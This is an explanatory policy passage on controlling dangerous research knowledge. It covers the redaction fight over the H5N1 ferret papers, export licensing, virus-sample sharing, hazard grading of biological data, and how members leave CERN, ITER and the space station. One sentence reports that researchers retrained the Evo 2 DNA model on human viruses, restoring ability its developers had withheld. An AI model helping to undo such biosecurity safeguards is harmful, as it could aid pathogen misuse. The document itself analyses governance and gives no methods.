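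Some newer projects don't give researchers copies of the data. All of Us, an NIH programme that aims to enrol at least a million people in the United States, keeps individual records on its own platform. Approved researchers run their analyses there and may take away only summary results, so the programme can end a researcher's access by closing their account, without asking for the data back.

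## What happened when a biological result could itself do harm?

Genome projects restrict data mainly to protect the people who gave DNA, but research on dangerous viruses raises a different problem, because the result itself may help someone cause harm. Someone who learns how to alter a virus may not need a sample of it or the laboratory that first made it. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, notes that scientists increasingly obtain a virus with particular properties by learning the technique for producing it rather than by receiving a specimen. This makes pathogen research the closest precedent for handling dangerous information, since nobody can recall a technique once others have copied it.

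A would-be attacker needs more than a written method. Enemark cites work by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that weapons programmes also depend on organisation and management, which do not transfer easily. However, Enemark doubts the common defence that a paper adds no risk if its methods are already public. A good paper gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, so its readers do not need the time and skill to do that themselves.

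### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu first infected people in 1997. It rarely infects people and almost never spreads between them, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go unnoticed.

NIH paid two teams to study whether the virus could become more contagious. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced an altered virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his team's result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka sent one to the British journal *Nature*.

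NIH did not realise that the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee. On 12 October 2011 couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight of its members, who had orders to destroy them after reading (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*). The rest of the board soon joined the review.

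After more than five weeks the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US health department passed this on as a request, because it had no authority over the journals. Both journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers also began a 60-day pause on this type of experiment, which ended up lasting a year.

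### Why redaction failed

Some people had good reasons to read the missing details. Health officials monitoring bird flu, for example, might want to check whether viruses in poultry were changing in similar ways. So in December 2011 the US government promised to set up a secure system for giving the full text to people with a legitimate need.

WHO brought 22 participants to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to consider how this might work. They included both lead researchers, the journals' editors and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. The meeting's report, reproduced in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists the questions they could not settle:

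- What would someone have to show to get access?
- Which organisation would decide?
- How could it deliver the details securely to laboratories all over the world?
- Would the recipients keep them confidential?

The participants agreed that nobody could build such a system quickly. Some also thought redaction would achieve little, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication of both papers, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. Two Americans did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the research (CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012)).

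Export law was a further obstacle. Once the two teams reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, they lost the US exemption for fundamental research, and both US and Dutch export controls applied. Sharing the results with only a few trusted colleagues abroad could therefore require several licences, even though publishing them openly might require none.

The NSABB ran into this itself when, before its next meeting, both governments had to issue special licences so that foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts had to hand back their paper copies. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials had told members that "it wouldn't be possible to have a sharing system for only some people" (GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012)). The board therefore had to choose between publishing the papers in full and leaving out the details that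 would be useful to the people who most needed them.

Withholding the details could also have offended the countries that supplied the virus. The experiments used material from Vietnam and Indonesia, and in 2011 WHO's members had adopted an agreement that linked access to such samples to a share of the benefits. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might see restricting the results as a breach of that agreement and become less willing to share viruses.

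### The board changes its mind

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, new data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

Both sides explained their reasoning in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research soon, because neither altered virus appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that the details might help countries monitor bird flu and prepare vaccines, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation.

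The minority thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that the health benefits would come soon, because monitoring was too weak to catch a contagious strain before it spread, and laboratory changes might not match those in nature. The majority and minority disagreed partly about the facts, reaching opposite conclusions from the same manuscript about how dangerous the virus was. One dissenter later complained to NIH that the review process had been flawed.

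It is unclear how much the board changed its advice because of the new evidence and how much because redaction had become impractical. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, suspects that the revisions were modest and mostly concerned wording and the value of the research. All 18 voting members still wanted a way to give sensitive results only to people who needed them.

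*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in May. Its editors also decided not to consider redacting key details from future papers or limiting access to selected readers. At least one leading journal had therefore ruled out using any system for restricted sharing that a government might later build.

### The Dutch demand for an export licence

Fouchier could not yet submit the revised paper to *Science*. On 19 April 2012 Dutch ministers told parliament that EU law required an export licence for detailed information on making listed pathogens, and that the manuscript contained such information (Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012)). Publishing without a licence could have led to up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. Many officials had wanted to stop publication, but export control was the only legal means they had, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding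 the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

The government held a closed meeting on 23 April with experts from the countries most involved, including Vietnam and Indonesia. Fouchier maintained that the work was basic research and needed no licence, but he applied for one under protest the next day. The government granted it three days later, without conditions, and *Science* published the paper in June.

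The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the requirement itself. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It rejected both of Fouchier's main arguments:

- Basic research: the court held that making a bird virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.
- Public domain: the methods were already known, but the team had made choices that led to new results.

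The court accepted that licensing could delay science, but gave priority to preventing the spread of biological weapons. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received its licence and had nothing to gain from winning. It did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. That October, Dutch ministers told parliament that the export control system remained in place (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2015)).

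Export control is hard to apply to publication because a licence normally names a recipient, while a journal has readers everywhere. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though foreigners could read it within minutes. Consistent licensing would also take a lot of work. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information about listed pathogens.

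The requirement also came very late, years after NIH had approved the project and after Fouchier had described the results in Malta. The Dutch academy of sciences proposed a permanent commission to advise researchers from the funding stage onwards. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its own offices had enough expertise.

Enemark proposes an option between censorship and full publication, in which a government could license the export of a complete paper to named scientists. This would solve the legal problem that defeated redaction, at least for exports from one country. But Enemark would also send the findings to the diplomats of every state in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that none could suspect a secret weapons programme. That would reassure governments, but findings shared with well over a hundred of them would probably not stay secret for long.

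### When Indonesia stopped sending samples

The agreement that Vietnam and Indonesia had an interest in protecting grew out of an earlier dispute. For decades, countries had sent flu samples to a WHO laboratory network, which used them to track the virus and select strains for vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, then one of the countries worst affected by H5N1, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's consent. Indonesia expected that in a pandemic, rich countries would buy most of the vaccine and Indonesians would go without.

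Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. Critics replied that viruses cross borders and that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because vaccine makers need recent strains.

Indonesia was in effect a supplier withdrawing from a collaboration. It could not recover samples that foreign laboratories already had, or erase what they had learned from them, but it could withhold new samples. This gave it considerable bargaining power, because flu viruses change and old samples lose much of their value. A country whose data did not go out of date would have had less bargaining power.

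The other WHO members agreed to negotiate, and four years later they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It is not a treaty, so its main obligations are in standard contracts:

- Laboratories in the WHO network share viruses with each other and should not seek patents on them.
- Vaccine makers that receive a virus must commit to at least two benefits from a list. They can, for example, donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserve that share at affordable prices.
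- Companies that use the network also pay about half its running costs, around $28 million a year.

The framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Its contracts apply to physical samples, which leaves a gap when a company can work from a genetic sequence instead. WHO has tried to defend the bargain more broadly, and in December 2011 it warned that the ferret research must not undermine the new framework, even though the researchers had received their viruses before the framework existed.

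### GISAID's conditions for access

Scientists had already begun to handle sequences separately. The GISAID database opened in 2008 as an alternative to public databases such as GenBank, where anyone can use a sequence anonymously. Some countries and laboratories had held back flu sequences because they feared better-equipped foreign teams would publish first.

GISAID is free, but users must identify themselves and accept its terms. They must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not share the data with anyone who has not registered. Contributors keep their rights to the data. Unlike the data access committees of the genome projects, GISAID does not judge each research project before releasing data. Its conditions mainly protect the people who supply sequences, and do little to stop a registered user from misusing the sequences.

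The terms persuaded many laboratories to share quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, GISAID became the main source of coronavirus sequences and collected more than 15 million of them. But users came to depend on a private organisation whose decisions they found hard to understand or challenge. In 2021, hundreds of scientists called for coronavirus sequences to go into fully open databases as well.

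The dispute sharpened in 2023, when GISAID accused an international team of breaking its terms and suspended their access. The team had found and analysed sequences that Chinese scientists had uploaded from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. The same spring, an investigation by *Science* reported that GISAID's founder, Peter Bogner, had used a false identity, and raised doubts about who oversaw the organisation. Contributors may share less without enforceable terms, as GISAID's defenders argue, but that does not explain why one organisation should write the rules, judge breaches and hear complaints with so little outside supervision.

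### The annex to the pandemic agreement

WHO's members have since tried to extend the flu bargain to other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that would create a system for sharing pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices.

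The members left the details to an annex, which they aimed to present in May 2026. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. Many developing countries wanted binding contracts and registered users, so that a company could not take a sequence anonymously and avoid its obligations. Several richer countries and drug companies worried that such conditions would slow research in an emergency. The United States, home to many of the largest manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026 and has rejected the agreement.

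The negotiators mainly argued about fairness. Registration could also help authorities trace misuse, but a system designed to spread samples and sequences quickly is not a way to decide which of them are too dangerous to share.

### Stopping the research, or grading the data

After the H5N1 dispute, US policy moved towards earlier review. Rules from March 2012 required agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens. NIH looked at 785 projects and identified ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. Officials could then ask researchers to change an experiment or limit what they published. The Congressional Research Service noted that this could revive the export problem, because research loses its exemption from US export controls if the government requires a security review before publication.

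In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that lack adequate oversight. The term covers experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by making it spread more easily. The order also paused such research in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy, and allowed agencies to bar violators from federal funding for up to five years. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the policy. Meanwhile NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, and many scientists complained that they could not tell which experiments the order covered.

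Stopping an experiment avoids the decision about whether to publish its result, but any benefits are lost. It also doesn't affect existing data, which matters more now that developers train AI models on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model released in 2025 that can write DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the published model further on human viruses and restored some of the missing ability.

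In February 2026 researchers from Johns Hopkins and several other universities proposed in *Science* that governments grade biological data by hazard, using five levels resembling laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to the small share from which an AI model could best learn how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could still work with those data on secure computers.

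One objection is that the same data help scientists design vaccines and spot dangerous new strains, so the controls could slow both. Experts may also disagree about the grades, as members of the NSABB did about a single paper. And grading can do little about data that are already public or that come from countries that do not take part. The proposal's supporters can reply that the most useful training data for a dangerous model are often expensive to produce and do not exist yet, so governments could still control them from the start. Poorer countries may be harder to persuade, because if they supplied viruses and only well-equipped foreign laboratories qualified to use the resulting data, they would have much the same complaint as Indonesia had in 2007.

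## What do members owe, and what do they keep, when they leave?

Indonesia stopped sending flu samples without serving a notice period. Members of CERN, ITER and the International Space Station must serve one before they leave, and their treaties also settle some of what they owe afterwards. The treaties deal mainly with dates, money and equipment, and much less with what a departing state's scientists and engineers have learned.

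### The three exit clauses

A state can leave any of the three by writing a letter. It does not have to give reasons or get the others' consent.

| | CERN, Article XII | ITER, Article 26 | Space station, Article 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Exit at the end of the financial year after the year of notice | The same | At least one year |
| Earliest date for notice | Seven years after the Convention took effect (29 September 1961) | Ten years after the agreement took effect (24 October 2017) | Any time |
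| Money owed | Nothing specified beyond normal contributions | The leaver's share of construction, plus its share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation | No sum specified; the partners try to agree terms |
| Continuing duties | None listed | Rights and duties that already exist, including licences | Protecting data and goods already received; liability rules |
| Special cases | The Council can set a minimum period for a programme | Euratom, the host, cannot leave | Canada must hand over what the United States needs to run the Canadian parts |

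CERN's clause is the shortest, but other articles of the CERN Convention affect a state considering withdrawal. By a two-thirds vote, the Council can require members to stay in a new programme for a minimum period, with a limit on the programme's spending during that period. The Council cannot later change the period or the limit if any participating member votes against the change. A state can also leave a single programme and remain a member, as long as it still takes part in at least one of CERN's basic programmes.

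The Convention's financial terms are harsher for states that join late than for states that leave. A new member makes a special contribution towards equipment the others have already paid for. A departing member gets no refund, but the Convention sets no exit fee. If CERN were dissolved, only the remaining members would share any surplus or cover any deficit.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* is stricter about money. A member that leaves still owes its share of construction, probably because the members supply most of the machine as finished parts and a missing part could delay everyone else. Article 26 does not specify whether the departing member must keep making its components or may pay cash instead. ITER would have to settle this when it works out the details of the exit in consultation with that member.

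A departing member owes money for decommissioning only if it leaves while ITER is operating. This has some logic, because operation makes the machine radioactive, and ITER is to build up its decommissioning fund during those years. But ITER is still under construction, so a member that left now would apparently owe nothing for dismantling it. A government with doubts about the project therefore has a reason to leave before the machine starts.

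Space station partners can leave most easily. The agreement, as the Government of Canada reproduces it, requires them to try to agree on terms before the exit date, but it doesn't specify what happens if they fail. Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm, is the exception. If it leaves, it must quickly give the United States any hardware, drawings, software, spare parts, tools and test equipment that the United States requests. The two governments must also negotiate an exit agreement, and if that agreement transfers the Canadian parts, the United States must pay adequate compensation. No other partner has to make such a handover, not even Russia, although the agreement describes the Russian and American modules as the station's foundation.

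### A letter sent in March 2027

Suppose a government sends its notice on 15 March 2027. At CERN, where the financial year is the calendar year, it would remain a member until 31 December 2028. The date would be the same at ITER, assuming ITER's financial year also follows the calendar. A space station partner could leave on 15 March 2028.

Under the CERN and ITER rule, how long a state waits to leave depends on when in the year its withdrawal notice arrives. A state that gives notice in 2027 leaves at the end of 2028, so it waits almost two years after an early January notice and about one year after a late December notice. Either way, the remaining members have a full budget year to make up the lost contribution.

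None of the three clauses reduces a member's rights during the notice period. The government in the example would keep its vote at CERN or ITER for another 21 months, and its staff could keep reading whatever they were entitled to read. This helps both sides arrange an orderly handover, but it also gives a state that wants to take knowledge with it plenty of time to collect documents.

### Yugoslavia and Spain leave CERN

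Two states have left CERN voluntarily, both mainly because of cost. Yugoslavia, a founding member, had trouble paying its contributions. According to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, it warned the Council informally in May 1961 and gave formal notice on 29 September, seven years to the day after the Convention took effect. It left at the end of that year.

Spain had joined in the early 1960s with very few particle physicists. CERN cut Spain's contributions by 50% in 1964, 35% in 1965 and 20% in 1966. Spain then asked for another 35% cut, starting in 1967, which the finance committee refused (CERN's *Spain quits*). The Council did allow a 20% cut, according to the Spanish physicist Manuel Aguilar-Benitez (2023, in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*). In the summer of 1968, Spain asked for a 50% cut for the next five years and announced that it would otherwise leave. Spain asked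 CERN to put this notice on hold while it looked for a way to stay, then confirmed in June 1969 that it had left on 31 December 1968.

Spain said it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (*Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN*, Physics Today, 1982). Aguilar-Benitez mentions another grievance, which is that Spain had offered a site for the accelerator at El Escorial, near Madrid, and the site did not make the shortlist. He suspects this grievance was more of an excuse than a cause.

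Under Article XII of the Convention, Yugoslavia should have stayed until the end of 1962 and Spain until the end of 1969, but each left a year early and so avoided a year of contributions. CERN's published accounts do not include the reason for the early departures. The other members may have seen little point in keeping a state that was struggling to pay.

Yugoslavia kept some connection to CERN after it left, with observer status at the Council until June 1992, when CERN suspended that status to comply with a United Nations embargo (CERN (1993)). Its industry lost more of that connection. Between 1960 and 1964 the Zagreb company Končar supplied CERN with 96 magnets weighing 352 tonnes in total, including the first magnetic lenses of their type in Europe. Deliveries continued for about three years after the exit, but new orders stopped because Yugoslavia was no longer a member, according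 to *Hrvatska na CERN-u* (Brigljević (2024)). The first Croatian group to take part in a CERN experiment joined in 1985.

Three of the physicists who had been building up Spain's main experimental group, at the nuclear energy board in Madrid, left the board. Some of the doctoral students who were at CERN stayed there or went to other foreign laboratories. The few researchers who remained in Madrid kept analysing photographs of particle tracks from CERN, and Aguilar-Benitez credits the group's survival to support from a CERN team led by Lucien Montanet. In 1973, more than four years after Spain left, a CERN committee approved an experiment involving the Madrid group. CERN had no formal duty to help them, but the knowledge was open and the physicists knew each other.

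Spain returned to CERN in January 1983, paying between 30% and 83% of its normal contribution over the first six years. By then it was much better prepared, and 20 years later it had about 270 experimental particle physicists and 150 theorists (Jarlskog, 2003, *Particle physics is thriving in Spain*). Spain still fell behind on its payments in 1992 and 1993, and again in 2011 and 2012, when it owed 137 million Swiss francs.

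### Austria changes its mind

On 7 May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN after 50 years. Membership cost about €16 million a year, which was roughly 2% of CERN's budget and 70% of Austria's spending on international cooperation in the natural sciences (Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009)). Hahn wanted to spend the money on research grants and on joining five smaller projects, including the European Southern Observatory. On 11 May, at a meeting in Vienna, he told CERN's director-general that Austria wished to leave at the end of 2010, the earliest date Article XII allowed (CERN (2009)).

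Hahn thought Austria could keep much of the benefit of membership without paying for it. The news agency AFP reported in *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009) that he called the exit a "pause" and pointed out that about 30 states already worked with CERN without being members. His ministry hoped to keep sending doctoral students to CERN on scholarships.

Austrian physicists disagreed. Christian Fabjan, who headed the country's institute of high-energy physics, predicted that without a strong link to CERN the field would fade away in Austria within five to ten years. Others warned that Austrians would become "second-class" citizens at the laboratory, and more than 32,000 people signed a petition against leaving (Banks, 2009, *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*).

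On 18 May, Chancellor Werner Faymann ended Austria's plan to withdraw from CERN. The cabinet had to be unanimous, and he said his party's ministers would not vote to withdraw. Austria had not yet sent CERN a formal notice, so it had nothing to retract.

Spain's experience suggests that a small group can survive outside CERN, so the physicists may have exaggerated the danger. But Spain's group relied on help from CERN's staff to survive, and Spain took 15 years to rejoin, so Hahn was probably too optimistic about how much a former member could count on.

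### Leaving ITER by other routes

No member has used ITER's exit clause. The United States left before the clause existed, and Britain, which lost its place, was not a member in its own right.

The United States was one of four equal partners in designing ITER in the 1990s. The first design would have cost about $10 billion to build. Congress ended American funding for the work, so the country dropped out in 1999. Europe, Japan and Russia then designed a smaller machine that would cost about half as much. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin.

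American physicists kept what they had learned from the first design, and after four years away their government became a full member on the same terms as Japan or Russia. The United States mainly lost influence, because the other partners made the decisions about the cheaper machine without it. But it also avoided paying for that work, so leaving was not obviously a mistake.

The ten-year ban on leaving was presumably meant to prevent a repeat, but it could not guarantee that members would pay. In December 2007, two months after the agreement took effect, Congress cut the coming year's American budget for ITER from a planned $160 million to less than $11 million. The United States remained a member and later resumed larger payments.

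Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, the European nuclear community, which it left when it left the European Union in January 2020. Under Article 21, the ITER agreement covers Euratom's territory and certain associated countries. Britain's trade agreement with the EU provided for it to continue as an associate, but a wider political dispute delayed this. In September 2023 the British government decided not to join. It said British industry had missed out during the delay, and promised up to £650 million for a national fusion programme.

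Article 26 did not govern Britain's exit, because the member was Euratom, which had not left. Britain therefore owed ITER no exit payment under that article. But British laboratories cannot easily rely on the article's protection for existing rights, which belongs to the parties to the agreement. Britain kept the expertise at Culham, near Oxford, where the European fusion machine JET had tested fuels and wall materials for ITER.

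The space station agreement deals with this situation more directly. If one European state leaves, Europe as a whole keeps the same rights and obligations, so the remaining European states must make up its contribution. At ITER, Euratom likewise still owed its full share after Britain left. Such a rule protects members outside the group from a dispute within it, but the rest of the group bears the cost.

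### How Brazil's part in the station lapsed

In October 1997 Brazil, which was never a space station partner, agreed to build six types of equipment for NASA in exchange for some of NASA's rights to use the station. The equipment included a platform for exposing experiments to space and several carriers for cargo. The US Department of State's *Space Cooperation* (1997) contains the agreement and lists delivery dates from November 2000 to December 2003.

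Brazil had expected to spend about $120 million, but its government cut the budget. The two agencies shortened the list of equipment, but Brazil still delivered none of it. By 2007 its participation had lapsed.

Brazil's arrangement with NASA had a detailed exit clause, modelled on Canada's. Brazil would have had to give a year's notice and, if asked, hand over equipment, drawings, software, spares and tools to NASA in return for compensation. These terms were of little use to NASA because Brazil had not built the equipment. Article 13 also made both sides' obligations subject to the money their legislatures provided, so Brazil could fall behind without clearly breaching the arrangement. If funding became a problem, Brazil's only specific duty was to tell NASA promptly and consult.

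NASA had meanwhile trained a Brazilian astronaut, Marcos Pontes, who flew to the station in 2006 on a Russian spacecraft at Brazil's expense. Brazil's engineers had also worked with NASA on requirements and designs. The arrangement obliged Brazil to keep protecting any marked data, but it also gave each side a free licence to inventions the other made while carrying it out. These licences were irrevocable, so NASA could not have withdrawn one over Brazil's failure to deliver.

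### Who pays CERN's pensions?

When a member leaves CERN, the largest unsettled cost is staff benefits. CERN runs its own pension fund and health insurance scheme, and will owe benefits to some of today's employees for many decades. The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal* puts the liabilities in CERN's accounts at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health cover. CERN's entire budget for 2023 was about 1.4 billion francs.

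If a departing member had to pay a share of this 10 billion francs in proportion to its annual contribution, the bill could be very large. Spain paid 7.26% of members' contributions in 2023, or 85.3 million francs. The same percentage of 10 billion is 726 million, about eight and a half years of Spain's contributions. The real figure would depend on CERN's valuation of its future obligations, which changes with interest rates and life expectancy.

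Whether a departing member has to pay anything is unclear. Member states asked CERN in the 1970s to study what would happen to staff benefits if a state left or the organisation closed. CERN has since given its staff and pensioners several guarantees:

- In 1986 the Council promised that CERN would pay the pensions people had earned until the last beneficiary's rights ended.
- In 1996 it approved the idea of a Swiss foundation that would take over the pension fund if CERN were dissolved.
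- In December 2022 it made a similar promise about health insurance.

CERN made these promises, so in practice the remaining members would have to finance them. The promises do not determine what a former member owes. CERN's management addressed that question in a December 2012 paper to the Council, *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal from the Organisation*. According to the CERN Staff Association's summary of the paper, the Convention requires members' contributions to cover all of CERN's liabilities, including the long-term cost of keeping the two schemes in balance.

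That argument supports charging a state for promises CERN made while the state was a member and could vote on the budget. A departing government could answer that the Convention refers to member states, which it will no longer be, and that Article XII requires no exit payment, though the drafters could easily have added one. It could also point to Yugoslavia and Spain, which left without any publicly recorded charge for pensions, although CERN's obligations were far smaller then.

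CERN's pensioners are more satisfied with the position. *Pension Guarantee History and Background*, by the pensioners' association GAC-EPA, lists the withdrawal of a member among the questions that CERN has "successfully addressed". This is reasonable for pensioners, because CERN must pay their pensions whichever states remain. But how the states would divide the cost still seems unsettled. The Staff Association reports Council decisions on purchasing power, CERN's debts to the fund and health insurance, but on withdrawal it mentions only the 2012 paper.

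If CERN's members cannot settle a dispute about the meaning of its Convention, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice unless they choose another method. This makes CERN better equipped to resolve such disputes than ITER or the space station, where arbitration needs the agreement of both sides.

### What a former member still knows

The treaties regulate knowledge mainly when someone has written it down and marked it. A former space station partner must keep protecting the marked drawings and software it received. A former ITER member keeps its licences and must not disclose confidential documents. CERN's exit clause does not mention information, which matters less because CERN publishes its results.

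None of the three exit clauses requires a departing state to return or destroy documents, although NIH imposes such a requirement on researchers when they finish with its controlled genetic data. The clauses also do not restrict where the state's engineers work next or how they use their general skills. They explicitly require a transfer of knowledge only from Canada to the United States, so that the station can continue to operate.

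A rule about skills would be hard to enforce, because engineers cannot easily separate what they learned at ITER from what they knew before. A ban on using that experience would also make governments reluctant to send their best people, and training those people is one of the reasons governments join.

The actual departures did little to test this gap, because none of the five countries left to use the project's knowledge against their former partners. Yugoslavia, Spain and Brazil had money problems, and the remaining members had more reason to worry that these countries would lose expertise than that they would misuse it. The United States and Britain already had strong fusion programmes, and both stayed on good terms with most of the remaining members.

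ITER's promise of peaceful use would matter most in such a case, but it may not outlast membership. Article 20 binds "the Members", which no longer include a state that has left. Article 26 preserves any "continuing" obligation that arose before the exit, and is most naturally read to cover technology the state received while it was a member. But the agreement does not explicitly require a departing member to remain bound, as it does France when France takes over the machine.

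## Why did CERN cut ties with Russia while ITER and the space station did not?

The states that withdrew from these projects before 2022 did so by choice and mostly on good terms. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many of Russia's partners wanted less to do with it, but Russia mostly wanted to stay. Russia was then an observer at CERN, a full member of ITER and one of the five space station partners. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024. ITER and NASA continued theirs, and both made new agreements with Russian organisations in 2026.

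### How CERN ended the cooperation

Russia had never been a member of CERN, so CERN did not have to expel it. CERN formalised its cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1967. By 2022 the relationship depended on a five-year agreement from 2019 and on Russia's observer status, which let it follow the Council's work without a vote.

The Council cut these ties in stages:

- March 2022: it suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. CERN's scientists also had to stop sitting on the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutions, and the reverse.
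- June 2022: it announced that it intended to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired.
- December 2023: it voted to do so.
- 27 June 2024: the agreement with Belarus expired.
- 30 November 2024: the agreement with Russia expired.

The December vote was necessary because such agreements renew automatically for another five years unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023). For Belarus, that deadline was 12 days away. If the Council had done nothing, Russia could have kept its agreement until late 2029.

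The decision also ended Russia's agreements with individual experiments, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). It applied to institutes rather than nationalities, so a Russian physicist at a German university could continue working as before.

In the meantime, the collaborations running the experiments had to decide how to credit Russian colleagues. A paper from one of the large detectors can have thousands of authors, each listed with an institute, and some physicists did not want to appear alongside Russian institutes that had expressed support for the war. For about a year the collaborations held back the journal versions of their papers while they argued, but still made new results public by posting them online without the usual author lists. In spring 2023 they decided to name the Russian scientists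 but not their institutes, describing the scientists only as belonging to an institute with a CERN cooperation agreement.

### Replacing people, money and work

Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Many had lived near the laboratory for years and would lose both their connection to it and their visas. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, said the laboratory had identified a few dozen people who could not or did not want to return to Russia. Some had signed statements against the government and would have been in danger there.

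Colleagues spent more than two years helping such people find new employers, and CERN gave priority to scientists it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 found posts with institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay.

CERN treated people who went back to Russian institutes like anyone else who leaves an experiment, so they remained authors on their experiment's papers for a year. The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses, and Mnich hoped to extend this for anyone who needed longer.

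CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's planned contributions, which were 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades over several years. The annual sum is less than 0.2% of CERN's yearly budget.

Replacing expertise was harder. Russian scientists had helped design, build and operate ATLAS, one of the two largest detectors, and the collaboration had to transfer their tasks and know-how to other institutes. An institute in Novosibirsk described a similar handover in 2024. Mnich thought the transfers had succeeded in most cases but that "there may be exceptions where science will suffer".

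CERN kept the equipment Russia had already delivered. One detector contained parts made from more than a million brass shell casings, which the Soviet navy had stored since the Second World War.

The Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable". But Russia had no obvious legal complaint, because either side could refuse to renew the agreement.

### The exception for Dubna

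Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists came from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and has its own agreement with CERN. The Council decided not to end that agreement, so a large part of the scientific connection with Russia survived.

JINR's participation continues under restrictions that date from March 2022, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting scientists. Existing projects may go on, but CERN and JINR cannot start new ones, and only scientists who were already involved may take part. If these limits last, the collaboration will shrink as people retire and projects finish.

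Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on the ATLAS experiment, argued that CERN should cut ties with JINR too. She told Physics Today that the issue was whether to work with institutes that "support the war and work on military and dual-use projects". By her count, JINR collaborated with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for obtaining, or trying to obtain, items for the Russian military. Public records showed Russia supplied nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. President Vladimir Putin visited JINR in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security. Gerson Sher, who spent decades promoting American scientific cooperation with Moscow, said if Putin was discussing the war effort with JINR's scientists, others should boycott the institute.

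Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist, wanted to keep JINR as a channel of communication. Alexander Glazov, also of DESY, grew up in Dubna and had found a joint CERN and JINR summer school inspiring as a student. He worried that without such opportunities, young Russian physicists might turn to China or use their skills for military work.

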